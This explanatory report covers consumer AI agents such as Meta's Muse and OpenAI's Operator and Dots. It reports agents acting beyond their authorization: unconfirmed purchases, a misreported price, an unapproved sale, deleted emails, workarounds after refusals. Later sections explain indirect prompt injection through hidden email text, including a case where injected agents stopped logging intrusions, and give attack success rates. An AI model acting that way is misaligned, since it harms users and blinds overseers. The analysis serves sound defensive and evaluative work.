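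Isolation also depends on the software that keeps the virtual machines apart. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 5 October, reported that one flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. A VM escape lets a program break out of its virtual machine, and some escapes also reach other users' machines. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* cites an unnamed Meta source from the same report, who called the fix hasty and said that many leading engineers consider a major data breach inevitable. Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari* says the security work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch.

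Companies often fix serious flaws just before a release, and none of these reports describes anyone stealing users' data this way. One anonymous source is weak evidence of what engineers at Meta generally believe. Still, an ordinary user could not tell whether the fix had made the app safer. Outside experts have a better chance, and Meta pays them up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw. Multiplayer.it reports that one of them, Patrick Wardle, found a flaw after launch that let other apps control a user's Muse.

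### The Confidential VM and remote attestation

Sentinel guards against mistakes by Muse, and the virtual machine separates users from one another, but neither stops Meta from accessing users' data. In September, Meta announced a "Confidential VM", promised for "later this year", that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta didn't mention the feature in its two November announcements, and as of early December 2026 there appear to be no news reports of a release or a published audit.

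The plan relies on a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that encrypts a program's memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. A user's phone would still need some assurance that the distant machine really works this way and runs the right software. Remote attestation provides it in a few steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if anyone had changed even one character.
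2. The phone sends the machine a random number.
3. The processor puts the hash and the random number in a report and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The phone connects only if the signature is genuine, the random number is its own, and the hash matches software that the company has published.

The same check can protect stored files. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a service that releases the key to a disk only after verifying the virtual machine. Under Meta's plan, the user's device would hold the keys, according to WIRED, which saw a draft of the technical paper.

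Attestation can therefore show which software is running and on what kind of chip. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors, so someone also has to examine the software itself. WIRED reports that Meta will publish the Confidential VM's binaries, the machine-readable form of its programs, and let selected security firms audit the source code regularly. AI Central found no timetable for the audits.

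Auditors have already examined Meta's closest existing system, which applies AI features to WhatsApp messages (Meta, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, 2025). NCC Group (2025) reviewed the source code in August 2025 and found no way around the system's limits on data use. It cautioned that the guarantees rest on fairly new AMD and NVIDIA technology with an imperfect record. It also concluded that outsiders could fully verify the system only if every file were open source and covered by attestation. Meta's plan for Muse would not allow this, because only the chosen firms would see the source code. Apple goes further in one respect, by entering every production version of its Private Cloud Compute server software in a public log, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) notes.

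A second audit found faults in the attestation itself. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system relied on the processor's firmware to report its own security updates, so an attacker with old, vulnerable firmware could report it as up to date. A summary by zabuqasem counts 28 issues, eight of them high severity. In one, the system loaded settings after it had computed the hash, so an attacker could insert code that the hash didn't cover. In another, the phone sent no random number, which could let an attacker who had stolen a session's keys keep using an old attestation report. These findings show why an audit is worth having and why "uses attestation" on a product page isn't enough to establish that the check works.

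Sheasha writes that Muse builds its own tools and edits itself, and a hash taken at startup can't cover code that the agent writes a week later. If the Confidential VM sends text out for inference, as the present machine does, Meta must also protect the model's servers in the same way, or it could read the notice there. Even a perfectly sealed machine has to send data to the streaming service to cancel the plan.

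Keeping the company out also makes it harder for the company to investigate when an agent misbehaves. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works at OpenAI, says designs of this general kind offer stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. Tetali also lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the open problems.

### Who could check each promise

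| Promise | What the user can check | What an auditor with access could check |
|---|---|---|
| No training after an opt-out | The position of the switch | Whether the training data leaves out that user |
| No sharing with ad systems | Nothing reliable | Records of where the data flows |
| A reset deletes everything | Whether Muse still has the information | Backups, logs and telemetry |
| Staff don't look inside | Nothing | Access controls and records of who used them |
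| The model never sees passwords | Very little | The source code and the model's actual inputs |
| Meta can't open a Confidential VM (planned) | Whether the app reports a successful check | Attestation, the binaries and the source code |

Until someone carries out the checks in the last column and publishes the results, the user has only Meta's word for most of these promises. Even then, an audit covers the system only as it was on certain dates. Attestation could show that Meta still runs the version the auditors examined. But on an ordinary phone, Meta's own app would perform that check, so the user would also depend on someone having inspected the app.

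A user's own experience, such as seeing a related advert, is weak evidence of where the data went. Suppose the user sees an advert for a rival streaming service the day after the errand. Muse might have leaked the information, but the user also visited streaming websites and belongs to an audience that such services target anyway. The advert is nearly as likely if Meta kept its promise as if it didn't, so it should barely change the user's mind.

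An auditor could find out much more than a user can. Meta's *Scaling privacy infrastructure for GenAI product innovation* (2025) describes tools that trace data from its AI glasses through web servers, logs, stored tables and calls to language models. If Meta traces Muse's data in the same way, an auditor could look for a path from users' mail to the advertising systems. The auditor would also have to test whether the tracing misses anything.

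### The people in the inbox

The parent on the family plan agreed to the streaming service's terms, but not to an agent reading their information. Everyone who has written to the user is in a similar position, because they never agreed to an agent reading their messages. They can't see the agent's permissions or switch off training, and they usually don't know that there is an agent.

Senders can't avoid this by choosing a private channel. A Meta employee testing Muse got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to a Reuters report summarised in NDTV Profit's *Meta launches Muse In UK*. Encryption protects a message in transit, but can't stop the recipient from giving software access to it afterwards. Meta reportedly believes that a bug, since fixed, caused most of the problems in the Reuters report. NDTV Profit doesn't make clear whether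 the bug caused this reminder.

The chance of exposure grows quickly with the number of recipients. If a share *p* of people have connected an agent to their mail, and they do so independently of one another, the chance that a message to *n* people reaches at least one connected mailbox is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With an invented share of 5%, an email about a family reunion to 20 relatives has a 64% chance of reaching one.

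Meta says that when it handles information from outside sources about people who don't use Muse, it doesn't link that information to any Meta account or store it in a way that would reasonably let the company identify them. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that Muse remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations, because a note about a friend's allergy is useless without the friend's name. Perhaps Meta is referring only to its own systems and not to the memory on the user's virtual machine. The promise also doesn't cover Muse users whose messages are in someone else's inbox.

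Data protection law in Britain and the EU exempts what individuals do with data for purely personal purposes, but not the companies that provide the means of processing it. The parent could therefore ask Meta for a copy of the data it holds about them. But if Meta stores the information as it says it does, it may not be able to tell which notes are about the parent, and so may not be able to hand them over.

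## How agents behave when an ordinary task is ambiguous or goes wrong

An agent can stay within its permissions, run on well-guarded computers and still cancel the wrong subscription, even with no attacker involved. In the subscription errand, the request may be vague, the user may be mistaken about something, a website may block the agent from finishing, the agent may lose track of an instruction, or a form may require more information than necessary.

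### A vague request

A user who asks an agent to "cancel the subscriptions I no longer use" hasn't specified what counts as use. A cloud storage plan may back up the user's photos every night but generate no email except a monthly receipt. A careful agent would list the subscriptions and ask about the doubtful ones, preferably in one message, before cancelling anything.

It needn't ask about everything. A question is worth the interruption when

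probability of a wrong guess × loss from a wrong guess > cost of asking.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong to cancel a streaming plan that the user could restart in five minutes. The expected loss is half a minute, so a question that takes a minute to answer isn't worth asking. If it has the same chance of being wrong to cancel the storage plan, and cancelling would delete ten years of photos, it should ask. But the agent has to estimate both the probability and the loss, and it may not detect that the photos depend on the plan.

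The best-documented case of an agent going ahead when it should have asked is from February 2025, when Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked in its own web browser. In his article, which NZ Herald reprinted, he says he asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged it in to grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. A few minutes after he left his computer, his card app notified him of an Instacart purchase.

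Operator had paid $13.19 for a dozen eggs, more than double the price it had found on another site. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, though Operator reported it as $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests the company knew of other cases.

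The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* relies on Fowler's report alone, but OpenAI's reply makes the main facts fairly certain. It is still unclear why Operator bought the eggs. Fowler had earlier allowed it to add more eggs on the other site to check the final price, and it may have treated this as permission to go further. But he had asked it to find eggs, and the request was fairly clear about who would decide to buy them.

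Reports about Muse in November 2026 describe similar behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, says a Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026) adds a case from Ars Technica in which Muse mistakenly signed an employee up for dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. Meta called the cases Reuters raised isolated incidents, and it told Ars Technica that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Neither article gives the employees' instructions, so it's hard to tell whether Muse misread a vague request or ignored a clear one.

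### A false assumption by the user

Sometimes the request is clear but rests on a mistake. A user might tell the agent to cancel a gym membership they believe is month to month, when the contract in their inbox runs until June and has a $150 fee for leaving early. A careful assistant that had read the contract would mention the fee before acting. An agent that did not question the request would cancel, and the user would learn about the fee from the bill.

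Users can also be wrong about what they have authorised the agent to do. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. He told the Associated Press that within a day it had agreed to sell his keyboard, given the buyer his home address and arranged an evening pickup (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). When the buyer arrived, he received an automatic reply from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available and knew nothing about the sale.

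Muse told Robb only afterwards. In a message printed in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, it admitted that the reply had made things worse and suggested that its automatic replies stop saying he was home when it couldn't verify that.

Robb said at first that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. His screenshots supported much of the story, but they couldn't show why Muse had acted as it did, as Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* noted before Meta had replied. Robb then reviewed the records with Meta's staff. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to message buyers, and the message template included a pickup address he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to check with him before accepting a particular offer.

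Meta said its review found no breach of Robb's privacy settings. That may well be true, and it shows how little the setting protected him. Sellers on Marketplace accept offers by sending a message, so permission to send messages in effect included permission to make deals. Robb had assumed these were separate. A careful assistant would still have asked him about the offer, since answering would have taken him a few seconds and a stranger came to his door as a result of the deal.

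The permission doesn't explain everything that went wrong. For another item, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press without further comment. (That the agreed price for the keyboard was also too low is Robb's own description.)

### A blocked step

Many companies make it harder to cancel a subscription than to start one. A gym's website might tell members to cancel by phone during office hours, which an agent without a phone can't do. A careful agent would report this and perhaps offer to draft a letter. A less careful one might try to stop the charges some other way, such as by deleting the user's payment card from the website. The membership would still be active, and the gym could treat the missed payments as a debt.

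Fowler's egg order is partly an example of this. Operator had found a dozen for $5.99 on the delivery site Mercato, which required a minimum order of $20. Fowler had allowed it to add more eggs, but it switched to Instacart instead. Changing shops was a reasonable way around the minimum, but by then Operator was no longer looking for the cheapest eggs.

An agent with broad access to a device has more ways around an obstacle. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages without Meta's usual connection tool. On an Android phone, it read them through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used the accessibility and screenshot tools, but on an iPhone the attempt failed. The test shows that the lack of an official connection may not stop Muse, though it doesn't show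 that Muse would look for the messages unprompted, because the testers had asked it to read them. The study by Salerno and colleagues includes a similar complaint about Codex, that it found another way to continue after its user had refused several requests.

Meta says Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. But a Meta employee found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. Google says users must grant this access deliberately. The employee and Google could be describing the same setup screen, if a user taps "allow" there without realising that notifications contain the text of private messages.

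### An instruction lost during a long task

Suppose the user starts the errand by saying, "Don't cancel anything my mother uses." The agent then reads several hundred emails, and by the time it gets to the family plan, it may no longer have that instruction.

This can happen because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, many scaffolds use context compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a model-written summary, and the agent continues from that. If the summary mentions the receipts but leaves out the instruction about the mother, the agent no longer has that instruction, so failing to follow it isn't disobedience in the ordinary sense.

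The risk grows with the length of the task. If an instruction survives each compaction with probability *q*, its chance of surviving *k* of them is *q*ᵏ. With an invented *q* of 95%, an instruction would survive one compaction nearly always but ten in a row only about 60% of the time. (A good scaffold can avoid the problem by storing the user's rules separately and adding them to every model call.)

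Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs whose case opens Yan's paper, blamed compaction for the loss of her emails in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw began deleting emails anyway, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

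The news reports all rely on her posts on X, but they disagree about the damage. TechBriefly says that OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry says only that the agent attempted to delete emails, and it attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue. She is well placed to diagnose the fault, but none of these reports includes an independent examination of the agent's records.

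The agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks, which, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, had gained her trust on small tasks. Her real inbox was larger. If her explanation is right, the agent could have managed the small inbox well for years without revealing the fault, because it never had to summarise its instructions there.

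A read-only token would have prevented the deletions even if the agent summarised the conversation badly. Her instruction to "ask me first" was just a sentence in the model's input, so it protected her only while it stayed there.

### Messages that nobody requested

Some failures don't begin with a request. The Straits Times describes a Meta employee who was getting regular weather and tide updates from Muse for fishing. One message also gave his Capital One balance as $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance as $5,899.57. He had never shared a bank account with Muse and feared that he was seeing someone else's balances. Other employees got messages about childcare requests they had never made and products they hadn't ordered.

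Meta said that the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of these messages and that the company had already fixed the problem. According to Infobae, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team had suggested in an internal post that Muse was inventing messages because its instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions. This explanation is plausible, since an agent that has to send a message may have nothing real to report.

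Neither Reuters nor the employee could determine whether the balances were invented or belonged to other users. Invented balances would be a nuisance, but balances from other users' accounts would mean that Muse was leaking people's financial data. These reports are also not enough to estimate how often such messages occur. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts about unwanted actions, many from a group where employees report problems, while the public had downloaded the app more than 10 million times.

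### A form that asks for too much

A streaming service's cancellation form might have fields for an account number, a reason for leaving, a date of birth and the names of everyone in the household. The service needs only the account number to cancel the subscription. A careful assistant would leave the optional fields blank and, if the form required the date of birth, would ask the user whether to provide it.

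A person filling in the form might skip these questions out of laziness. An agent doesn't have that reason to skip them, and with access to the inbox it can probably find every answer. It may also treat an empty field as an unfinished task. Being good at long forms therefore makes an agent more likely to give away information for no benefit.

Whether an agent *should* share information depends on more than how secret the information is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the main theory of this, contextual integrity, in a 2004 article and later a book. On her view, privacy requires that information flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it be kept secret or under their control. A patient expects a doctor to discuss their illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even though both conversations reveal the same fact.

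A flow of information has five parts: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. In Robb's case, the information was his address, the sender was an agent writing as him, and the recipient was a buyer. Sellers on Marketplace routinely give buyers their address, but on the understanding that the seller has agreed to a sale and expects a visit. Muse broke those terms, though the other four parts of the flow were as usual, so Robb could reasonably object even if the disclosure complied with every setting he had chosen.

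The theory is hard to apply where norms are unsettled. People know roughly what a doctor may repeat, but they have had little time to form expectations about what a friend's agent may read. Nissenbaum doesn't treat existing norms as final, since a new practice may serve people better, but someone still has to decide whether it does.

### Tests of what agents disclose

Contextual integrity suits automated testing because it breaks privacy into parts that a researcher can vary. In an invented test case for the subscription errand, the user asks the agent to write to the streaming service for a lower price. The inbox contains a message from the user's mother saying that she has lost her job and watches shows on the family plan to take her mind off it. The agent needs to mention the plan and the current price. It has not been told to keep the job loss private, and nobody is trying to trick it.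 The researcher checks whether it also mentions the job loss.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, *PrivacyLens*, from 493 short descriptions of inappropriate flows of information, each covering the five parts. A model expanded each description into a story and then into a record of an agent at work, including the emails or notes the agent had read. The model under test then took the final step, usually writing a message, and another model judged whether the message revealed the sensitive fact. GPT-4 leaked in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to respect privacy.

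Those models are long out of date, but one finding still matters to anyone judging an agent by talking to it. The models did much better when asked directly whether a disclosure was acceptable than when they had to write the message themselves. An agent can therefore give a sensible answer about privacy and then leak the information while doing the task.

PrivacyLens gives the model a written record of earlier steps, so the model never has to navigate a website. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is a more realistic test in which agents use functioning copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for managing software projects. In each of its 246 tasks, the agent receives material, such as a chat log, that mixes information it needs with private details it doesn't need. The standard is data minimisation, which allows an agent to use sensitive information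 only if the task requires it.

AgentDAM also measures whether the agent completes the task, because an agent that did nothing would never leak. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all used sensitive information unnecessarily. Instructions that explained data minimisation and gave examples reduced the leaks. This is mildly encouraging because a company can easily add such instructions to its scaffold, but a user usually can't see whether it has.

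*MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) later tested agents that negotiate or collaborate with one another. In its 200 tasks, the private information is relevant to the outcome, so an agent can't succeed by withholding everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed up to about 51% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to about 35%, despite explicit instructions not to. These figures aren't comparable with those from PrivacyLens, because MAGPIE's tasks give the agent a reason to disclose, but they suggest that newer models still had the problem in late 2025. Robb's sale involved some of the same difficulty, because a seller has to reveal an address eventually, but not to everyone who makes an offer.

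### Tests of overstepping and failing to ask

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023) tested whether agents do damage when the user leaves something out. Ruan, Dong and colleagues had one model imitate tools such as an email account or a bank, so that an agent's mistakes would do no real harm. The instructions in the 144 test cases were incomplete but not malicious. Even the safest agent took a risky action with potentially severe consequences in about 24% of them. Human reviewers agreed that about 69% of the failures the system flagged would also be failures in reality, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

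In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) tested newer models as agents that operate a desktop computer. They looked for what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency to keep pursuing a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their 90 tasks cover three forms of it. An agent may overlook something in the surrounding material that should have stopped it, make its own assumptions when a request is ambiguous, or continue with a goal that is contradictory or impossible. These forms are close to the false assumption, the vague request and the blocked step.

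Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed this behaviour in 80.8% of cases on average. The tasks were designed to provoke it, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary errands go wrong. But when one of these conditions arose, models from 2025 usually carried on. Extra instructions to be careful reduced the failures, but a substantial share remained. In some runs, the agent identified the problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway.

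Research on programming gives some evidence on whether agents know when to ask for missing information. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) removed details from requests to fix software and let agents question a simulated user. Asking could improve results by as much as 74% over working from the incomplete request alone. But the models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones, so they often didn't ask unless prompted. Consumers' requests probably leave out even more, since people don't usually write specifications for everyday tasks such as managing a subscription.

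All of these tests used models in research scaffolds, and companies have since released newer models. Muse and Dots also add their own rules and checks, so they may do better or worse than the published figures suggest. The tests are therefore more useful for identifying risky situations than for predicting how often either product will fail in them.

### Why a successful demonstration reveals little

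A demonstration normally uses a clear request, a working website and a short task, and careful and careless agents behave much the same under those conditions. If a careful agent succeeds 97% of the time and a careless one 95%, seeing one success should barely change the user's estimate of the odds that the agent is unsafe.

A run of successes isn't much better if the difficult conditions are rare. Suppose that one errand in fifty contains one, and that a careless agent mishandles half of those, while a careful agent mishandles none. The careless agent then fails in 1% of errands, and its chance of completing 20 without a failure is

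0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A user who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the agent is careless should move only to about 1 to 4.9 after 20 errands without a problem. These numbers are invented, but the odds will shift only slightly whenever problems are uncommon. Franco's agents found him some unused subscriptions in ten minutes, which is good evidence that they can search a mailbox but little evidence of what they would do with a family plan.

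Demonstrations can even make a careless agent look better than a careful one. Fowler complained that Operator's constant pauses for information were among its biggest limitations, and most people watching it would probably have agreed. Yet the eggs arrived because Operator did not pause when it should have.

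## Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

The failures above happened without anyone trying to misdirect the agent, but an attacker can do so by sending its user an email. A message that looks like a renewal notice might also tell the agent to forward the user's bank statements to the sender. If the agent obeys, a stranger gets the statements even though every permission worked as designed and nobody broke into an account.

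### How a model mistakes data for instructions

A language model takes in one long stream of text, usually the company's rules first, then the user's request, then whatever the agent has fetched, such as emails. *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a guide from Akamai, which sells web security, traces the problem to this mixing of trusted instructions and untrusted text. The scaffold can mark where each email begins and ends, and developers train models to treat the text between the marks as information rather than instructions. But a cleverly worded email may overcome this training.

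In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Gilles Walbrou of the security firm DataDome compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents. Language models don't separate instructions from other text as firmly.

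An agent can't ignore every instruction in an email either. In the subscription errand, a gym might write that members must cancel through their account page by the 20th, and the agent needs to follow that instruction. It has to work out which of a sender's instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker will try to write instructions that seem to serve it.

An inbox is especially exposed because anyone who knows the address can send the agent text, while an attacker with a website has to wait for the agent to visit.

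Attackers are already trying to manipulate AI agents through emails and web pages. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found fraudulent emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and any AI assistant reading the message. Three months earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These findings don't show how many agents followed the instructions.

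### Why watching the agent doesn't help

Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* explains that an email can contain words that don't appear on the screen but the agent still reads. Even a user who opened every message before the agent did could miss them.

The attacker also chooses when to attack. Ordinary difficulties, such as an ambiguous receipt, turn up by chance, so a user who has seen the agent run many errands has at least some idea of how often they occur. An attacker can practise on their own copy of the same agent and send nothing until they have a message that works. A year without problems is therefore very weak evidence that the agent will handle that message safely.

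An agent that nobody has attacked looks the same as one that resists attacks. If no malicious message has arrived, an uneventful month is equally likely with a safe agent and an unsafe one, so it shouldn't change the user's estimate of how safe the agent is. If some did arrive, the agent's ignoring them would be evidence of safety, but the user usually doesn't know about them. A successful attack can also go unnoticed. Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point told Clubic about a company whose agents searched its security logs for signs of intrusion. Attackers planted an instruction in the logged data, and the agents stopped recording the attackers' activity until the attackers used a final hidden message to make them resume.

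A user could test an agent by emailing themselves a harmless planted instruction. If the agent obeyed, that would show it is vulnerable to such instructions, but a refusal would be much weaker evidence that it is safe, because an amateur's attempt probably resembles attacks that developers already train against.

### The newest test results

Developers can test an agent against thousands of attacks. They typically plant an instruction in a simulated mailbox or website, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether it does what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo, an academic benchmark from 2024, tested agents this way with simulated email and banking, but its published results are for models that companies have since replaced.

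The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The result also depends on whether attackers can adapt. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist them all and still fail against a new one.

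OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the test closest to the subscription errand. OpenAI tested Dots, which run on Astra, using 100 simulated inboxes with 500 emails each, of which 166 were attacks meant to make the agent disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. The attacks were written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that had information about the agent's task, tools and rules for when to ask for confirmation. In another version, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on what the agent had done. No attack succeeded in either version.

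The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded. If attacks succeed at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. For 16,600 attack emails, the upper limit on the success rate is then about 0.02%. But the same agent received all 166 attacks in an inbox, and the first few may have made it more likely to resist the rest. If each inbox counts as one trial, *n* is 100, and the results are compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 3% of inboxes that receive this many attacks. The agent could also be less likely to resist an attack in a real inbox, where one message in several thousand might be an attack.

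OpenAI's human testers had more success than GPT-Red. They found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed the confirmation rules in response. OpenAI launched Dots while still working on known vulnerabilities. It reasoned that attacks usually took considerable preparation, needed either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

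Anthropic tested Opus 5 both alone and with added safeguards. One safeguard is a set of probes that inspect what the agent's tools return before the model acts on it. The strongest setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Both companies also used attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected in public competitions.

| Target | Attempts | Could attackers adapt? | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
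|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots, flooded inboxes | 16,600 emails | Not to the agent's responses | Confirmation rules; others not stated | None |
| Dots, one email rewritten | 2,638 | Yes | Confirmation rules; others not stated | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | 15 per scenario | No | On | 8.5% chance within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 15 per scenario | No | Off | 2.0% chance within 15 |
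| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Yes | Off | 3.7% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 in a browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Yes | Auto mode | None |
| Claude Opus 5 operating a computer | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes | Probes | 0.25% of attempts |

These are large improvements. In the same browser test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. (Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, so the figures for Opus 5 don't describe its whole current range.)

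Independent tests are harder to find. *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It omits the number of attempts and whether attackers could adapt, and it covers models rather than the products built on them, so the numbers are of little use to someone choosing an agent.

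### Why the figures can't be ranked

It would be natural to read the table as showing that Claude Opus 5 is about four times as resistant as Astra. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, show what is wrong with that:

- 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests of planted instructions, averaged over attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*
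- 20.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks, as Anthropic measured it
- 27.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's attacks, according to OpenAI
- 52% in another OpenAI test, where the model came across a message board full of improper instructions

One model's rate ranges from under 4% to over 50%. The highest figure is explained by OpenAI having repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke failures. The gap between 20.0% and 27.0% is more informative because both companies used the same firm's attacks and the same number of attempts. But Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810, including some from April.

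To correct for the different attacks, one could scale Astra's 8.5% by 20/27, the ratio of Sol's rate on Anthropic's set to its rate on OpenAI's. This gives about 6.3%, still three times Opus 5's rate, but it assumes that the change in attacks affected the difficulty equally for Sol and Astra. The attacks were written against particular models, which affects the results. Anthropic says that the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because Gemini was one of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks.

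The safeguards also differ. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested its Claude models without any. For competitors' models, Anthropic used the publicly available versions, which may or may not have had safeguards. One of these was Meta's Muse Spark, which had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. That rate doesn't apply to Muse, which adds Sentinel and the models that screen incoming text.

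Even one company's models rank differently depending on the setting. Claude Mythos 5 did nearly as well as Opus 5 against Gray Swan's attacks, which succeeded 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts. But in the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against it, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser and worse when operating a computer. VentureBeat noticed that Opus 4.8's rates also differed widely between coding and browsing. A low rate for coding is therefore weak evidence that a consumer's agent will resist attacks when it reads mail and visits websites.

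Readers also have no long series of results to follow over time, because companies drop tests once their models nearly always pass. Anthropic has stopped reporting one Gray Swan benchmark for this reason, and OpenAI has retired two of its own tests. Dropping them is sensible, since a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them.

### The risk from many messages

A low rate per message can still add up. If each malicious message succeeds 1% of the time and the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

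1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

With a rate of 0.01%, the result would be about 0.5%. Attempts are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next, and the published tests suggest that they often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat's article on Claude Opus 4.6 report how success rates grew with repeated attempts on earlier models. The following table compares those rates, and Anthropic's figures for Sol, with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

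| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are all lower, most likely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Opus 5's results when operating a computer without safeguards are an extreme case. Attackers succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have affected around nine scenarios. An average rate may therefore combine a few setups that are very easy to attack with many that are very hard to attack, and users can't tell which kind they have.

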